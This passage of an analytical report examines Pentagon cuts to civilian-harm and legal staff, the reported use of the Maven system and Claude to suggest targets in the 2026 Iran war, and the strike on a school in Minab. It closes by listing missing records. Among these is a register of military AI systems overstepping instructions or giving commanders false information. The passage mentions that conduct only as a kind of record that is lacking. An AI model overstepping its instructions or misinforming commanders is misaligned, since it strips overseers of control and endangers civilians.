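Hegseth then asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the program. ProPublica reports that nine chose the 65 percent cut, which preserved the most, and that the heads of the nuclear and cyber commands rejected all three options. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, asked to keep its whole team. It warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification".

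In March 2025, staff learned that the policy office and the center would close, Ismay and Khan reported in *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm*. By June, the Army had folded the center into other policy offices. *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reported that one Army official described this as streamlining and another as "strategic sidelining".

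The table combines figures from ProPublica, Just Security and an April 2026 letter to Hegseth published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026).

| Part of the program | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Just under 200 | About two dozen, some part-time |
| Center of Excellence | Nearly 40 | 7 |
| Central Command team | 10 or 16, depending on the source | 1 |
| Joint Special Operations Command | An office | None |
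| Specialists on target development teams | Present | Removed |
| Annual funding | About $80 million | $11.6 million, which Congress provided without a Pentagon request |

The program lost nearly 90 percent of its staff, a much deeper cut than the 65 percent that most commanders had chosen. Central Command had said it needed at least nine people to function. ProPublica reported that the command later refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

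Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, defended the change when Senator Mark Kelly questioned him at a hearing (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Demands Answers on Cuts to Civilian Protection Staff*). Cooper said the nine people who had left the office were still working to reduce civilian casualties and were helping the command move "from compliance to culture" (AOL, *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut*). Spreading specialists through a headquarters could work, since planners may listen more readily to a colleague than to a separate office. But outsiders can't easily tell how much time those specialists spend protecting civilians, and specialists who work for the planners are in a weaker position to challenge them.

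The Inspector General warned that the cuts might also mean the Pentagon was not following the civilian casualty policy that the law requires. The Inspector General found that Hegseth had never announced a decision on the February 2025 proposals, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They ended funding for the data platform, lost staff and stopped holding steering committee meetings. The under secretary for policy, Elbridge Colby, said reviews were under way but rejected the recommendation to write a compliance plan.

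The loss has had at least one practical effect. After the raid on Venezuela in January 2026, the monitoring group Airwars tried to report civilian casualties to Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive such reports, according to The Intercept (2026). The Pentagon referred Airwars to the Center of Excellence, which by then had lost most of its staff.

In April 2026 Colby proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff, roughly the size most commanders had picked in early 2025, and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. The commanders endorsed the proposal. ProPublica reported in August that a partial revival might come soon, but it is unclear whether Hegseth has approved one.

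### Military lawyers

Military lawyers check target lists against the law of war, including Central Command's list of preselected targets (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). "Any lawful use" terms make the lawyers' advice more important.

In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. Later that year he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. It is unclear how many went or how many of those had been advising on strikes, so the 600 figure does not measure how much legal advice on targeting shrank.

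Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice of the services' top lawyers, but it does not guarantee that those lawyers keep their jobs. The dismissals may have made other lawyers more cautious about objecting to a strike, but this is hard to measure because there is no record of objections that lawyers chose not to raise.

### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

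Albergotti writes that Maven suggests targets and helps staff decide which to hit first and which munitions and how much fuel to use. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, which worked inside Maven, does not create targets directly but helps identify "points of interest". This can be true even though it reportedly generated roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, if a suggestion became a target only when a person approved it.

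Albergotti's sources said AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets. Fixed targets such as bases usually come from lists that analysts have compiled over decades.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media gave the death toll as 168, though news reports differ on whether that number includes the adults killed. A UN fact-finding mission attributed a combined total of at least 178 civilian deaths to this strike and another one. The other strike killed 22, which implies at least 156 deaths at the school. No one has published a final count.

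The school stood beside or inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images analyzed by The Washington Post (2026) show that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area was visible by 2017. The Decoder, a technology news site citing the Los Angeles Times, says an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note because their systems did not share it. According to Gizmodo's summary of New York Times reporting, the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the school as a target and passed the label to Central Command.

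Staff had later chances to catch the error. Cohen's sources in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* say that databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war. People normally recheck a target in the last day or two before a strike and can ask for computer vision software to compare old and new images. Albergotti could not find out whether anyone did so for Minab.

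Several bodies have examined the strike:

- The military completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment within a week, and these indicated that the United States was responsible. As of early July it had not ordered the third, a full review of the intelligence.
- A general officer from outside Central Command led a separate investigation, which the Pentagon announced in March. Lawmakers say he submitted a report in April, and Central Command has held it since.
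- The UN mission reported on September 17 that it had "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

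Cohen's sources disagree about why the third stage is missing. Some called its absence unprecedented for such a prominent strike and suspected that the Pentagon wanted to avoid embarrassment. A US official said the outside investigation replaced the third stage, and that Central Command needed more time because the failures went back years. The official's account fits what is known about the 2019 note, but does not explain why the Pentagon has withheld even an unclassified summary, which about two dozen Democratic senators requested in July.

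No published inquiry has established whether AI caused the strike. The New York Times reported in March that the military's investigators examined whether AI models or data programs were to blame, and anonymous officials told the paper that this was "unlikely". Albergotti's sources went further and blamed human analysts. Both accounts date from the first weeks of the investigation, when few people could have known the full history of the target.

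The reported facts point to old records and human decisions. If the UN mission is right, the missile hit the building its operators had aimed at, so the mistake was in choosing the target. Even if AI did not choose the target, Maven might have moved the site up the list or recommended the weapon, but it is unclear whether it did either. Anthropic has said it does not know whether Claude was involved.

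Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the deaths, because software could have detected the new walls and an internet search would have found the school. This is plausible for a system that compares recent images or searches public sources, but less so for a model that only summarizes the military's own database, which was the source of the error.

The senators who wrote to Hegseth in April linked the strike to the cuts in civilian protection staff. The link is reasonable to investigate, because those specialists did work such as finding schools near military sites, and Central Command had warned of misidentified targets. But no inquiry has established the link. A full team of 16 could not have rechecked a thousand targets in a day, though it might have caught the school earlier while reviewing the target list, which analysts had built over years.

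If Cohen's sources are right that the warnings worked and commanders went ahead anyway, the Minab strike is evidence that written checks depend on the people who apply them. It is weaker evidence that changes in AI policy made such errors more likely, because the outdated records went back years and Biden's AI rules were still formally in force on the day of the strike.

The wider casualty figures also do not isolate the effect of weaker safeguards. The 2025 air campaign in Yemen killed 153 civilians and wounded 243, figures the Pentagon confirmed in its annual report. ProPublica found that by the start of the Iran campaign, American forces had carried out more strikes worldwide than in all four years of Biden's term. More strikes will tend to kill more civilians even if each one is as careful as before. Researchers would need to compare error rates for similar strikes, which the Pentagon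 does not publish.

### Missing records

Several kinds of record would help settle the disagreement, and most of them probably exist inside the government:

- **Waivers.** There is no public count of the waivers that officials have granted, either for autonomous weapons or through Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board.
- **AI incidents.** No public register lists cases in which a military AI system misidentified a target, overstepped its instructions or gave a commander false information.
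- **Rejected targets.** The military has not said how many of Maven's suggestions officers turned down, or how long they spent on each.
- **The Minab report.** It could show whether any AI system handled the target and at which step.
- **Staffing.** There is no full public account of how many lawyers and civilian harm specialists now review targets at each command.

The share of suggested targets that officers rejected would be especially informative. Rejecting one in five would show that they were exercising judgment and that the model was often wrong. If they rejected almost none, either the model was very accurate or approval had become a formality, and investigators would have to check a sample of the approved targets to find out which.
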